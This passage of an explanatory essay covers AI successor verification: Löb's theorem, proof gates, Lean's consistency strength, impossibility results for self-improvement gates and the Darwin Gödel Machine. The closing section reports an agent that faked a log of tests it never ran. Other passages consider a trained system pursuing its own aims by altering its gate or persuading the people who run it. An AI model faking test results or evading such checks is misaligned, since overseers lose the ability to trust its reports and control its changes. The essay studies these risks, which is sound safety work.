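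This works because finding the proof makes the statement true. In the railway example, a proof that a plan causes no collisions has no effect on the trains, so the agent cannot make the plan safe by proving that it is. Payor's program is closer to FairBot, since good′ is about whether proofs will exist.

How large k must be is an open question. Suppose a system S proves □P → P in at most k symbols. By Löb's theorem, S also proves P. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, asks for the smallest function F such that S always has a proof of P with at most F(k, |P|) symbols, where |P| is the length of P. Levine writes that a polynomial bound with explicit constants for one standard system would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". Critch's theorem also requires f to outgrow its lower bound, and someone must still establish this inside a specific proof system before anyone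 can calculate a threshold for FairBot.

Earlier work on such programs used an unspecified extension of Peano arithmetic and assumed that its proofs were short enough. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) instead chose a specific system and formalized it in Lean. The system adds to Peano arithmetic two constants, for "cooperate" and "defect", and one axiom stating that one constant is 0 and the other is 1. Lean's kernel has checked each outcome they report, although a few of these theorems are conditional on an open question about proof lengths.

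In one of their results, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect meets FairBot with the same limit k. FairBot defects and the other program cooperates, whatever the limit. Swapping the two actions throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns each program into the other, so the two must choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. The result is a reason to avoid the rule "accept a successor unless there is a short proof that it is dangerous", because a program that trusts by default can lose even when no short proof exists that its opponent will defect.

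Duclaux and colleagues also point out that a failed search for a proof is different from a proof that the search will fail. Once k is fixed, T can prove the failure, but the proof may need more than k symbols. A predecessor with the same limit may therefore be unable to predict a successor whose decisions depend on finding no proof.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. The proof of the theorem turns "ψ is provable" into "φ is provable" and then applies the assumption that φ is true if it is provable. This argument can fail when "provable" is replaced with "at least 99 percent probable", because doubts add up when beliefs are combined. An agent that is 99 percent sure of "if P, then Q" and 99 percent sure of P may be only 98 percent sure of Q. If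 the agent also knows its own probabilities only approximately, the argument starts with 99 percent for ψ and ends with slightly less than 99 percent for φ. It then breaks down because the assumption covers only sentences at 99 percent or above.

An agent cannot know its own probabilities exactly, but it can come very close. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász worked out how close in a 2013 draft, *Definability of truth in probabilistic logic*. They proved that there is a coherent way of assigning a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ such that, for all fractions a and b:

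if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

If the probability the agent gives a sentence lies strictly between two numbers, the agent is certain that it does. An example shows why the end points are excluded. Let λ be the sentence "λ has a probability below 1/2". If P(λ) were below 1/2, the agent would be certain of this, and therefore of λ, so P(λ) would be 1. If P(λ) were above 1/2, the agent would be certain that λ is false, so P(λ) would be 0. Both are contradictions, so P(λ) is exactly 1/2, and the agent is unsure whether it is exactly 1/2 or a tiny amount less. The agent knows its own probabilities almost perfectly, but no practical computer could work them out.

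Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction, a computable approach, in 2016. A logical inductor gives each sentence a price between 0 and 1 every day, as if the sentence were a share that pays 1 if it is true. By Levine's summary, its defining condition is that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy and bounded risk can make unlimited profits from these prices. One consequence is a form of self-trust, which Payor describes in the discussion of the chocolate problem. Given that its future self will assign probability p to an event, the inductor's own probability for the event converges to p.

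Convergence only guarantees long-run behaviour, so the inductor may hold almost arbitrary beliefs in its first days and can make any finite number of bad judgements without violating the condition. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page lists two attempts from 2018, one with a title ending in "Why it's Hard", to get tiling from logical inductors or from probabilities more generally.

Someone in the discussion of Payor's post suggested accepting a small probability of failure in each generation. That probability has to shrink along the chain. If every successor has a 1 percent chance of refusing chocolate, the chance that 100 generations all accept it is only about 37 percent. If the chance of refusal is 1 percent in the first generation and halves each time, the chance of any refusal in an endless chain stays below 2 percent. Payor replied that such figures are only as reliable as the distribution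 behind them, and that the agent needs a reason to think the distribution is sensible about safety.

Demski and colleagues look at agents that maximise expected utility. They say an agent trusts its later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify it. A set of properties tiles if the agent at earlier moments trusts itself at later moments in this sense. This definition is about stability, and an agent with harmful goals could be as stable as a harmless one.

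Agents that follow the usual decision theories do not always tile. Suppose that a powerful being, which can predict the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. After heads, an ordinary agent sees only the loss and refuses, so its earlier self has a reason to modify it. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this conflict. Its agent chooses the action that it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything:

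on observing o, take the action a with the highest E_p[ u | "I do a when I observe o" ]

Here u is the utility and p is the agent's prior, its probabilities before any observation. In a later version of UDT, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, that is, its responses to all possible observations. This version tiles almost trivially if utility depends only on how the agent behaves and not on whether it modified itself to behave that way. But the agent then has no later self to trust, because it has already made every decision in a single calculation. This violates the Vingean principle, so the theorem about the version that chooses one action at a time is more interesting.

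To see how it works, suppose that a railway controller could edit itself in the morning, so that it will respond to a report of evening fog by closing the line. The proof that it will not strictly prefer to do so runs as follows:

1. Editing itself is worth exactly as much as pretending to edit itself and then closing the line in the evening anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best possible combination of a morning action that is not an edit and an evening action.
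3. The controller expects that if it later takes the evening half of the best combination, whatever that turns out to be, the result will be worth at least as much as the best combination.
4. The controller is certain that the evening action that looks best by itself is also the evening half of the best combination.
5. The controller is certain that it will choose the evening action that looks best by itself, because it knows its own decision rule.

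So leaving itself unchanged is worth at least as much to the agent as making the edit. Steps 1, 3, 4 and 5 are assumptions, which the paper calls Fine-Grained Fairness, Faith in Joint Argmax, Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure, and only step 2 follows from the definitions. A further assumption, Limited Self-Modification, is that an edit changes the response to only one observation and cannot force further edits.

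The assumption behind step 3 largely replaces the soundness schema that an agent using proofs would rely on. It amounts to trusting that the agent will later judge correctly what is best. Demski and colleagues call it rather strong, compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and regard it as almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The assumption behind step 4 excludes situations in which the agent fails to coordinate with itself. For example, the agent might have to press a button twice, without remembering its first choice, and earn $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to choose red, it will choose red as well.

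Limited Self-Modification matters most for successors, because replacing a whole AI system changes its responses to a vast number of observations at once, which the theorem does not cover. The researchers expect that the restriction can be relaxed a good deal, but not entirely for agents that learn from experience, because such an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself in a finite time. They describe their results as mathematical sketches, and conjecture that some extra conditions on logical induction would allow a version of the theorem for agents with limited computing power.

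*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned follow-up, weakens the assumption behind step 3. If the agent's trust in its later choice is off by at most ε, an edit to itself can look at most ε better than no edit. The paper then describes an agent that learns over repeated rounds, and argues that its average error over all rounds so far tends to zero. The result still needs fairness, limited edits and reliable feedback about rewards. It also needs the truly best action never to be an edit, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

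An average error that tends to zero also allows endless mistakes, as long as they become rare. An agent that errs badly in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 20 such errors in the first million rounds, and its average error still tends to zero. This is acceptable for an agent that trades shares, but one bad decision may be too many when the decision is whether to hand over control.

### Trust outside the logic

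An agent that acts on proofs in T already relies on T, whether or not it can prove T sound. The rule "carry out b if T proves that b implies G" makes sense only if the agent takes the theorems of T to be true. Some people conclude that the obstacle is an illusion. They argue that soundness is a claim about how the symbols of T relate to the world, so it does not belong among the theorems of T. On this view, the agent can hold it as a belief alongside its logic and trust another program's proofs as much as its own.

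The objection is that this gives the agent no instruction to act differently. If the belief does not affect the railway agent's actions, the agent still finds no proof that its successor is safe and rejects it. If the belief does affect them, the designer can write it as an axiom, which leads back to the chain of weaker theories, where the agent can accept a successor that uses T but not one that shares its belief.

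Defenders of the idea reply that a successor's beliefs don't matter as long as it produces valid proofs in T. That is right if the successor only hands over proofs, because the agent can check each one. But a successor that acts on its own conclusions does not wait for the check, so the rule by which it acts is what matters.

The designer can build the trust into that rule without adding an axiom:

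carry out b if T proves that b implies G, or if T proves that b does nothing except build a successor that follows this same rule

T can often prove from a program's code that the program follows the rule, and Löb's theorem is not an obstacle, because the rule does not require T to prove anything about its own soundness. If T is sound, every plan that any generation carries out on the railway will satisfy G. The drawback is that the agent approves successors for the form of their rule and not for what they will achieve. Every generation has to keep T, so none can extend or repair it. If T contains a false axiom about how quickly trains brake, all the successors will inherit it.

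Another option is to change the logic of belief. In provability logic, the standard logic of the □ sign, Löb's theorem is valid, but the principle that whatever is provable is true is not. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes other consistent logics for agents that reason about their own beliefs. The paper leaves open whether agents based on these logics would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as Critch's programs do.

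| Remedy | Assumption | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric polymorphism | The theorems of T_κ are true for every κ, and the goal refers to κ | The agent cannot prove safety for a definite number of successors, and goals with a deadline do not fit |
| A new proof for each successor | T is sound, which the designer has to believe | The agent proves that proofs will exist, not that they will be right, and it refuses some harmless successors |
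| Limits on the length of proofs | The successor never relies on a proof longer than its limit | The cost of trust grows with the limit, and the exact overhead is unknown |
| Probabilities, as in the theorems of Demski and colleagues | The agent has faith in its later choices, coordinates with itself and lives in a fair world | The theorem covers edits to single responses, not whole successors, and no practical agent is known to meet the assumptions |
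| Trust outside the logic | The designer is right that T is sound | As a mere belief it changes nothing, and as a fixed rule it ties every generation to T |

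## Would the obstacle stop proof-checked successors today?

Löb's theorem would not stop most of the successors a company could put behind a proof gate today. The railway argument assumes that the successor acts on proofs it finds itself, that its predecessor must prove beforehand that all those actions will be safe, and that both write their proofs in a single theory T. LessWrong's page on tiling agents explicitly assumes that all the agents share the same axioms. A proof about fixed code involves no successor of this kind, and current AI systems have no theory T that determines what they do. The obstacle returns when a system has to prove that its successor's own gate is reliable, and much then depends on which theorem people ask it to prove.

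### A proof about fixed code

Suppose a successor includes a program that decides which files the rest of the system may open. Its builder submits the code with a Lean proof that the program never opens a file outside a certain folder, whatever the request. A gate on a separate machine checks the proof, and the people who run the gate have read the specification. The file program does not act on proofs, so nobody has to show that proofs it finds later will be right. Löb's theorem is therefore irrelevant here, as it is to the proofs about larger(a, b), Signal and the 123 software libraries.

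The people who run the gate still rely on T being sound, but they do not have to prove its soundness in T, just as the railway's engineers did not.

A successor may use a prover in its work without bringing the obstacle back. For example, an assistant might answer mathematical questions by searching for proofs in Lean. If its code prevents it from writing outside its folder regardless of what the search finds, the proof of that restriction does not depend on whether the assistant's theorems are true. The obstacle can arise only when the successor's safety depends on the truth of what it proves.

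The same holds for a long line of successors. If a company replaces its system every month and the same outside gate checks each version, the thousandth handover is logically no harder than the first, because no version has to verify the next. The systems must not be able to tamper with the gate, and it can guarantee only properties that someone can prove about the code.

### A successor with its own gate

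A company may want the system itself to approve later versions, perhaps because people are too slow. The successor's code then includes a copy of the gate, and there are two theorems that the company could demand about it:

- **Whatever passes is safe.** For every program Y, if the gate accepts Y, then Y is safe.
- **Nothing runs unchecked.** For every program Y, if the successor starts Y, then the checker has accepted a proof that Y is safe.

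The gate accepts a program Y when it has a proof in T that Y is safe, so "whatever passes is safe" means □safe(Y) → safe(Y) for every Y. As with the railway plans, T cannot prove this for all programs, since some are dangerous.

"Nothing runs unchecked" means that the successor performs the check before the launch, not that the accepted proofs are right. T can prove this order from the code, much as an engineer might prove that a server checks a password before it opens an account.

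Safety carries over to later successors only if the definition of "safe" requires it. A safe program does no direct harm, as the specification defines harm, and starts another program only after its checker has accepted a proof that the new program is safe in the same sense. As in Payor's remedy, the definition refers to itself only through the proofs. Someone who believes T is sound can then reason down the chain, as in the chocolate problem, and conclude that every program in it is safe.

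Every step of this argument assumes that T is sound. The system cannot prove this in T, but people already relied on it when they let the first successor run because of a proof in T. They need no further belief about logic to accept "Nothing runs unchecked." But accepting it makes other mistakes more serious, because a single kernel bug or gap in the specification can affect all later generations if no person looks at them.

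The theorem also depends on what counts as starting a program. If a successor emails a design to someone who then builds and runs it, the launch will not appear in a formal model of the operating system.

An agent built like the one in the 2013 paper approves a successor only if it has a proof that the agent's goal will be met, so it needs the theorem that whatever passes the check is safe. A company can settle for the theorem that nothing runs unchecked.

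### A successor with a different checker

AI systems will probably try to replace the checker, perhaps with a faster one. This is harmless if the rules of proof stay the same, because the old system can prove in T that whenever the new checker accepts a statement, T has a proof of it. That claim is only about which proofs exist, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent the old system from proving it. Jared Davis built the prover Milawa (2009) this way. It starts with a simple proof checker, which verifies a more powerful one, which verifies the next. Each accepts only statements that the first could have accepted.

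In *Lean4Lean* (TYPES 2025), Mario Carneiro set out to prove a theorem of this kind about Lean. Lean4Lean is a complete checker for Lean, written in Lean. It checks Mathlib and the libraries it depends on in about 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the official kernel. The theorem is that any expression the checker accepts obeys Lean's typing rules, which Carneiro wrote down separately. He has proved this for the main body of the checker, as long as the collection of earlier definitions stays fixed. The proofs for adding new definitions, and for the inductive data types, which much of Lean depends on, are still missing.

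The finished part also assumes that an expression has essentially only one type. Carneiro published a proof of this in 2019 but later found a mistake in it, and now calls the statement a conjecture. Another assumption is strictly false, though no expression that the checker can be given in practice contradicts it. Carneiro's proof does not exploit that falsehood, but a hostile prover allowed to use the same assumption could prove anything.

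The work has nevertheless uncovered a bug in the kernel. The kernel labels each expression with a 20-bit number that records which variables it contains. Carneiro could not prove that this number was always right, and found that in a very deeply nested expression it overflowed and was reset to zero. The kernel would then treat the expression as containing no variables, and a variant of the trick made two different levels of Lean's logic equal. The developers have fixed the bug.

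MetaRocq, a verified checker for Rocq written in Rocq, assumes without proof that its computations always finish, and at the time of Carneiro's paper it could not yet check Rocq's standard library. Carneiro doubts that anyone can prove in Lean that a checker for the whole of Lean always finishes, because such proofs usually need axioms about as strong as the logic they concern. Lean4Lean avoids needing such a proof by stopping after 1,000 nested calls, a limit high enough to check Mathlib.

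A correct checker is no use if its logic is bad, so someone also has to prove that the logic's rules lead only to truths. According to *Lean4Lean* (2026), a POPL programme entry for a talk, nobody had formalized that proof for Lean as of January 2026. The theorem about the kernel con-leche has since filled much of this gap, but it relies on an assumption about set theory.

### How strong Lean's logic is

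In Lean, every object has a type. The number 3 has the type Nat, Nat has the type Type 0, Type 0 has the type Type 1, and so on forever. These universe levels prevent paradoxes such as a collection that contains all collections, and each extra level lets Lean prove more.

Set theory has a similar ladder. Its standard axioms, ZFC, cannot prove that there are any inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that the sets below one of them together satisfy all of ZFC. Carneiro's 2019 thesis showed that Lean is consistent if, for every finite n, ZFC is consistent with the extra axiom that there are n inaccessible cardinals. Werner's translations between type theory and set theory had already shown, in effect, the converse. The thesis is about an older version of Lean and does not cover features added in Lean 4, some of which later work addresses.

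Two theories can be equiconsistent, meaning that each is consistent if the other is, and still prove different things. Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, give the example of ZFC plus the axiom that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, so is this theory, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, but it proves a falsehood. Suppose a shutdown program searches for a contradiction in ZFC and switches the AI system off when it finds one. The theory proves that the program will eventually switch the system off, but if ZFC is consistent, the search never ends. A gate that used the theory would still pass the program.

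Consistency is enough to make a theory's proofs that something never happens trustworthy. If a program did open a forbidden file, a finite calculation would show it, and any reasonable theory could prove the result of that calculation. A consistent theory therefore could not also prove that the program never opens the file. Proofs that something will eventually happen need more than consistency to be trustworthy.

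Bresolin and Mamino close this gap for Lean. They prove that Lean and ZFC with arbitrarily many inaccessible cardinals prove the same theorems about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, including claims about what a given program will do. *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?* (Rute, 2025) sketches the reason. Models of each system can be built inside the other, and these models contain the same natural numbers as the system they are built in, so a fact about numbers carries over. Someone who accepts these cardinals can therefore accept what Lean proves about a successor's code.

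### Descending through the universe levels

These results suggest how an AI system that uses Lean could prove "whatever passes is safe" about a successor that also uses Lean, as long as the successor has fewer universe levels. This construction is an inference from the published results, and nobody appears to have carried it out. Let Lean(k) be Lean with its universe levels capped at k, and let ZFC(k) be ZFC with k inaccessible cardinals.

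1. Lean(k + 2) can build a model of ZFC(k). This is Werner's construction, which Bresolin and Mamino restate with the levels counted.
2. ZFC(k) can build a model of Lean(k), give or take one level. Rute (2024), in *Theory of Lean with n universes*, asked whether something like this was true, and Carneiro replied that it follows from the thesis. The model has the ordinary natural numbers, so ZFC(k) proves that whatever Lean(k) proves about numbers is true.
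3. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers. If safety is defined by what a program does on a formal model of a machine, then "for every program Y, if Lean(k) proves that Y is safe, then Y is safe" is a statement about numbers. By step 2, ZFC(k) proves it.
4. The model in step 1 has the same natural numbers as Lean, so Lean(k + 2) proves the statement too.

A system whose gate uses Lean(k + 2) can thus approve a successor whose gate uses Lean(k). Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because the two theories are different. Lean without a cap can also prove the statement in step 3 for each particular k, but not for all k at once. Any single Lean proof uses only finitely many levels, so a proof for all k would amount to a proof in Lean that all of Lean is sound, which Löb's theorem forbids.

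Each handover lowers the cap by two levels, or possibly three, given the uncertainty in step 2. Participants in Rute's discussion estimated that Mathlib requires four or five levels. If the first system starts with 100 levels and each handover removes three, the cap stays at five or above for 31 handovers. A designer could also start much higher, since Carneiro recalls that the kernel's built-in limit is about two million levels.

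A clumsy proof of even a trivial statement can use several levels, and one participant worried that the kernel might pass through higher levels while comparing types, without this showing in the text of the proof. Carneiro proposed putting the cap inside the kernel, so that it rejects any expression above the limit. A real chain would need a verified kernel with such a cap and a formal proof of all four steps. Con-leche is a good start, but its theorem assumes the set theory that step 1 would have to build.

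### Adding axioms

A successor might instead use a stronger theory than its predecessor's, with new axioms. Nada Amin's *climber* is a small working example of a system that checks new axioms before adding them. A language model proposes a new axiom scheme for a simple logic, along with a proof in Lean that every instance of it is true. If Lean's kernel accepts the proof, the scheme joins the logic. If Lean reports an error, the model gets one more try.

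The starting logic has only "if … then", falsehood and a symbol for provability that has no rules of its own. It cannot prove Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, which is true for every assignment of "true" and "false" to p and q. The project shows this by using a third truth value between the other two. Under suitable rules, everything the starting logic proves gets the top value, but Peirce's law can get the middle one. Adding the law as an axiom lets the extended logic prove it, and a general theorem guarantees that no logic extended in this way proves a falsehood.

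The project also adds the soundness schema for the starting logic, which lets the extended logic prove that the starting logic is consistent. The starting logic cannot prove this itself, but only because it has no rules for the provability symbol, which is a much simpler reason than Gödel's.

This works because Lean is far stronger than the logics it proves sound. The documentation describes the project as a one-step skeleton and sketches how to repeat the step, giving each new logic the soundness schema for the previous one. The sequence could be long, but Lean would have to be able to prove every logic in it sound. Lean cannot prove itself sound, or Lean with an extra axiom, because any contradiction in Lean would also be a contradiction in the larger theory. People who want a successor to use such an axiom have to judge the axiom themselves.

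### A successor that relies on learned judgement

Current AI systems write formal proofs, but they do not choose their actions by proving theorems. When an agent decides that a new training method is good enough to use, the decision comes from its learned weights, perhaps after it has looked at some test results. Its conclusions do not all follow from a set of axioms and rules, so there is no theory T to which Löb's theorem could apply.

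This does not make such a successor trustworthy. Armstrong observed that the obstacle does not affect agents that reason with probabilities but, as Demski and colleagues note, did not show that such agents can trust their successors. The predecessor still cannot foresee what the successor will decide. In the railway example, it at least knew that every future plan would be provably safe in T. With a learned successor, it knows only how the system behaved in tests, and the system may later face situations unlike any of them.

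In principle, people could treat the trained network as fixed code, since its output is the result of a very long calculation. Proving that the network never produces a certain kind of output would not run into the Löbian obstacle, though it might be hopelessly difficult for other reasons. People can also put the learned system behind a proof gate. Its judgement then affects which successors it proposes, but only those that pass the gate can run.

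### Why better provers do not help

If T is consistent, the proof that the railway agent lacks does not exist, so AI systems cannot find it, even though they now write proofs that mathematicians expected to take years. The obstacle limits what T can prove, so a faster search does not help. The program in the chocolate problem could not accept its own copy even with an oracle that determined exactly which statements were provable.

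If an AI system produced a checked proof in Lean that Lean is consistent, the people running the gate should be alarmed, because either Lean is inconsistent, the kernel has a bug, or the formal statement does not mean what it seems to mean. They could offer a reward for such a proof as a test, since any success would expose a fault in the trusted base.

Better provers help with proofs that exist but are long. These include proofs about fixed code, proofs that a new checker follows the old rules, and the four steps of the descent through Lean's universe levels. Claude's work on con-leche suggests that such proofs are feasible.

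### The dispute over practical importance

People began to argue about how much the obstacle mattered in practice soon after *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* came out in 2013. Its abstract attributes the difficulty to building the formalism "in the most straightforward way". Critics, including some with experience in program verification, thought a less naive approach would avoid it.

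Their main argument was that an AI system can choose successors that are easy to reason about. No method can decide for every program whether it is safe, but engineers regularly verify programs they designed to be verifiable. A system could, for example, divide all possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list which groups can lead to which, adding a link whenever it is in doubt. Checking that no path leads to a forbidden group is then a finite calculation. If the list omits no real link, the result also holds for the world.

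One critic imagined a robot arm that bakes cakes in a box with a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan that might press the button. If the robot proposes to replace a slow sorting routine in its own code with a faster one, there are no grounds for a veto, and the critic asked why changes that lead to better cakes should be any different. Others pointed out that people predict their own behaviour fairly well without formal proofs, and that nobody had described a concrete AI system that runs into the obstacle.

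Defenders of the research replied that the critics had mistaken the problem for undecidability. The defenders had themselves started by requiring a proof with every change. The designer of such a system reasons that it is safe because it makes only changes it has proved safe. The defenders think the system should be able to reason the same way about its successor, but this reasoning cannot be carried out in T. The first system also cannot examine every later design. The millionth will rest on principles the first cannot understand, so the first has to judge it by the process that will produce it.

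They also argued that if a system changes itself a billion times and the total risk of a disastrous change is to stay below 1 percent, the average risk per change has to be around one in 100 billion. They agreed that ordinary human reasoning does not run into Löb's theorem, but they doubted that informal reasoning could be that reliable and saw formal proof as the only plausible way to reach such a low risk.

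Events since then have mostly supported the critics about the near term. AI systems have proved many useful things about software without running into the obstacle, because the proofs concerned fixed code. The defenders' example of a billion changes has become less far-fetched now that agents do much of the coding at AI companies. But even a billion changes run into the obstacle only if each system has to justify its successor's gate by itself. If people justify the gate once and it stays the same, every change can come with its own proof.

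One recent proposal would do this deliberately, keeping a "meta-level" (the part of the system that controls how the rest learns and changes) fixed and letting everything else improve. In a proof gate, the fixed part would be the theory, the specification and the rule that nothing runs unchecked. The checker's code could still change, since T can prove that a faster checker follows the same rules. Supporters hope that guarantees will be easier to prove for such a system and that it could still become very capable. But no later generation could correct the specification, so any harm it mistakenly failed to prohibit would stay permitted throughout the chain.

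Some researchers who worked on the obstacle have lost interest in agents that rely on proofs, because they expect results about probabilities to be strong enough. They also doubt that a fixed meta-level is reliable when the rest of the system is trained. If designers do not know what algorithm the training has produced, they cannot rule out that it pursues its own aims, including changing the fixed part. If the gate runs on a separate machine, a proof about fixed code could show that the learned part cannot alter the gate directly, but it would not cover attempts to persuade the people who run the gate to change it.

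## Can an automatic gate accept every good successor and no bad one?

No automatic gate can do this for all possible programs. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that any gate that always reaches a verdict will accept some successor that is no improvement or reject some successor that is one. A proof gate can avoid bad successors only by refusing some good ones. Gates that rely on tests can accept changes that nobody can prove useful, but they also let some bad ones through.

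### A program that does the opposite of the verdict

Moser and colleagues treat AI systems as programs and give each program a score for what it does. A successor is good if its score is higher than that of the system it would replace. The gate is also a program. It receives the current system and a proposed successor, and it must always stop and accept or reject the successor. A gate is sound if it accepts only good successors, and complete if it accepts every good successor.

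Even a very simple score causes trouble. Let a program score 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and let it score 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. The current system, Old, outputs 0 and so scores 0. Someone now proposes a successor called Contrary, which works like this:

1. Run the gate on Old and Contrary.
2. If the gate accepts Contrary, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects Contrary, output 1.

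Contrary needs its own text for step 1, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such a program exists. The gate always stops, so it must either accept or reject Contrary. If it accepts, Contrary outputs 0 and is no better than Old, so the gate is not sound. If it rejects, Contrary outputs 1 and is better than Old, so the gate is not complete.

The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, such as a success rate on a benchmark or an expected reward in a simulated world, as long as one program can score higher than another. Contrary imitates the lower-scoring program if the gate accepts Contrary, and the higher-scoring one if the gate rejects Contrary.

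Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, from 1953. The theorem states that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. "Scores higher than Old" is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so the theorem covers it. Moser and colleagues' proof goes further by constructing, for any given gate, a program that defeats it, and they have formalized their main theorems in Lean.

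### Search, chance and secrecy

A company might not need a verdict on every proposal, only a search program that goes through a list of proposals and returns one good successor if there are any. Moser and colleagues show that this is also impossible in general, even if the searcher can read the code that generates the list. In their proof, the generator first proposes a variant of Contrary and then only copies of Old. The variant runs the searcher on the generator's code and outputs 0 if the searcher picks the variant and 1 if it does not. The searcher therefore either picks a bad successor or misses the only good one.

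Letting the gate toss coins does not help either. Suppose such a gate judges every pair of programs correctly with probability at least 2/3. Because the gate always stops, another program could try every possible sequence of its coin tosses, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if this is at least 1/2. That program would always be right, which the theorem rules out.

Keeping the gate's code secret makes Contrary harder to write. But a program that defeats the gate still exists, and a builder that sees enough verdicts may learn to predict them. The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because a successor cannot run a person as part of its code, though the person can still be wrong.

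### What time limits restore

Guarantees are possible again if the score counts only what a program outputs within a fixed number of steps and the gate considers a fixed number of proposals. The gate can then run Old and every proposal for that many steps and return the first proposal that scores higher than Old. By this measure, it never picks a bad successor and always finds a good one if there is one. Contrary is harmless here because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than the step limit, so it scores 0.

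The measured score can still rise while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which this happens at every update. The version below has ten tasks. The measured score is the number of tasks the program solves within the time limit, and the true score is the number it would solve eventually.

| Version | Solved quickly | Solved slowly | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
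|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update speeds up one task and breaks another that the gate already counted as a failure. No program in the chain refers to the gate or tries to deceive it. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss. They do not establish how fast the true score can fall if the builder adapts to the schedule of longer checks.

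### The price of insisting on proof

A proof gate accepts a successor only if it is given a proof that the successor is better. Checking a proof takes finite time, so the gate always stops. If its trusted base is right, the gate is also sound, meaning it never accepts a successor that isn't better. A gate with both properties can't be complete, so there are better successors it would reject.

A gate that relies on proofs and accepts no bad successor misses infinitely many good ones. Suppose the current program runs forever without output and the new one outputs 1 at once. To prove that this is an improvement, we would have to prove that the old program never outputs 1, and for some programs that never do, there is no such proof. A computer could list every pair of programs that the gate would ever accept by checking all possible proofs. But no computer can list every pair in which the new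 program really is better, because such a list would provide a way to decide which programs ever output 1. If the gate missed only finitely many of these pairs, adding them to the first list would produce the second, which is impossible.

Schmidhuber conceded that, even with unlimited computing power, the Gödel machine must ignore changes it cannot prove are improvements. This didn't worry him, because he thought humans couldn't do much about an improvement without a proof either. That is true of anyone who demands certainty, but engineers adopt unproved changes every day because they do better in tests.

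A gate that refuses infinitely many good programs may still lose little in practice, because nobody may ever want to build most of them. Critics of the research on the Löbian obstacle pointed out that a builder can also choose a design that is easy to prove things about. For example, it may be hard to prove that a search will always finish, but easy if the builder adds a counter that stops the search after a million steps. The drawback is that the counter will occasionally stop a search that needed longer.

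Some self-modifying systems already follow this approach. According to *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), the SEVerA system lets agents evolve under formal contracts for their outputs, with verified fallbacks. A fallback can make proof much easier, because a new component can fail without the whole system breaking its contract. But restrictions on what a system may change can rule out improvements. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a system that may edit only approved parts of the software around its language model, and acknowledges that the system's safety rules can reject useful deeper changes.

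How many good successors the gate rejects depends mostly on what must be proved. If a program must never open a file outside its folder, a builder can often find a version that is both useful and provable. If the successor must do better work, as in the Gödel machine, there may be no provable version. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a coding agent that gains a new tool for running tests. The tool may help or confuse the agent, depending on the task and on how the underlying language model was trained. The researchers consider it impossible in practice to prove most changes beneficial, so their system tests them instead.

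### Keeping what scores well

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, built around a language model that does not change. The agent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and if it does well, it moves on to larger sets of up to 200. All agents that can still edit code go into an archive. Any of them may become the parent of a later agent, though the system favours those with high scores and few offspring.

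After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairs to real software, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The improvements included more precise editing tools and making several attempts and choosing the best. They also carried over to another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the first agent solved 19 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent. All these models are old now, and one SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

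The archive is more permissive than a gate that accepts only improvements. Twice in the SWE-bench run, an ancestor of the best agent scored lower than its parent. A gate that rejected every drop in score would have ended that lineage. A version that always built on the latest agent did worse because one bad change made the next improvement harder.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine takes this into account by rating each agent on how well its descendants perform. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem by the machine's designers that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true ratings could simulate the Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate the ratings from the descendants it has tested.

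Benchmarks also encourage cheating. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, about a system the company helped develop, reports that an agent faked a log of tests it had never run. The log became part of the agent's working notes, so the agent later treated its changes as tested. The researchers then ran the system with a new score that rewarded agents for not inventing tool use. To detect invented tool use, they inserted special markers whenever an agent really used a tool and looked for those markers in the model's own text.

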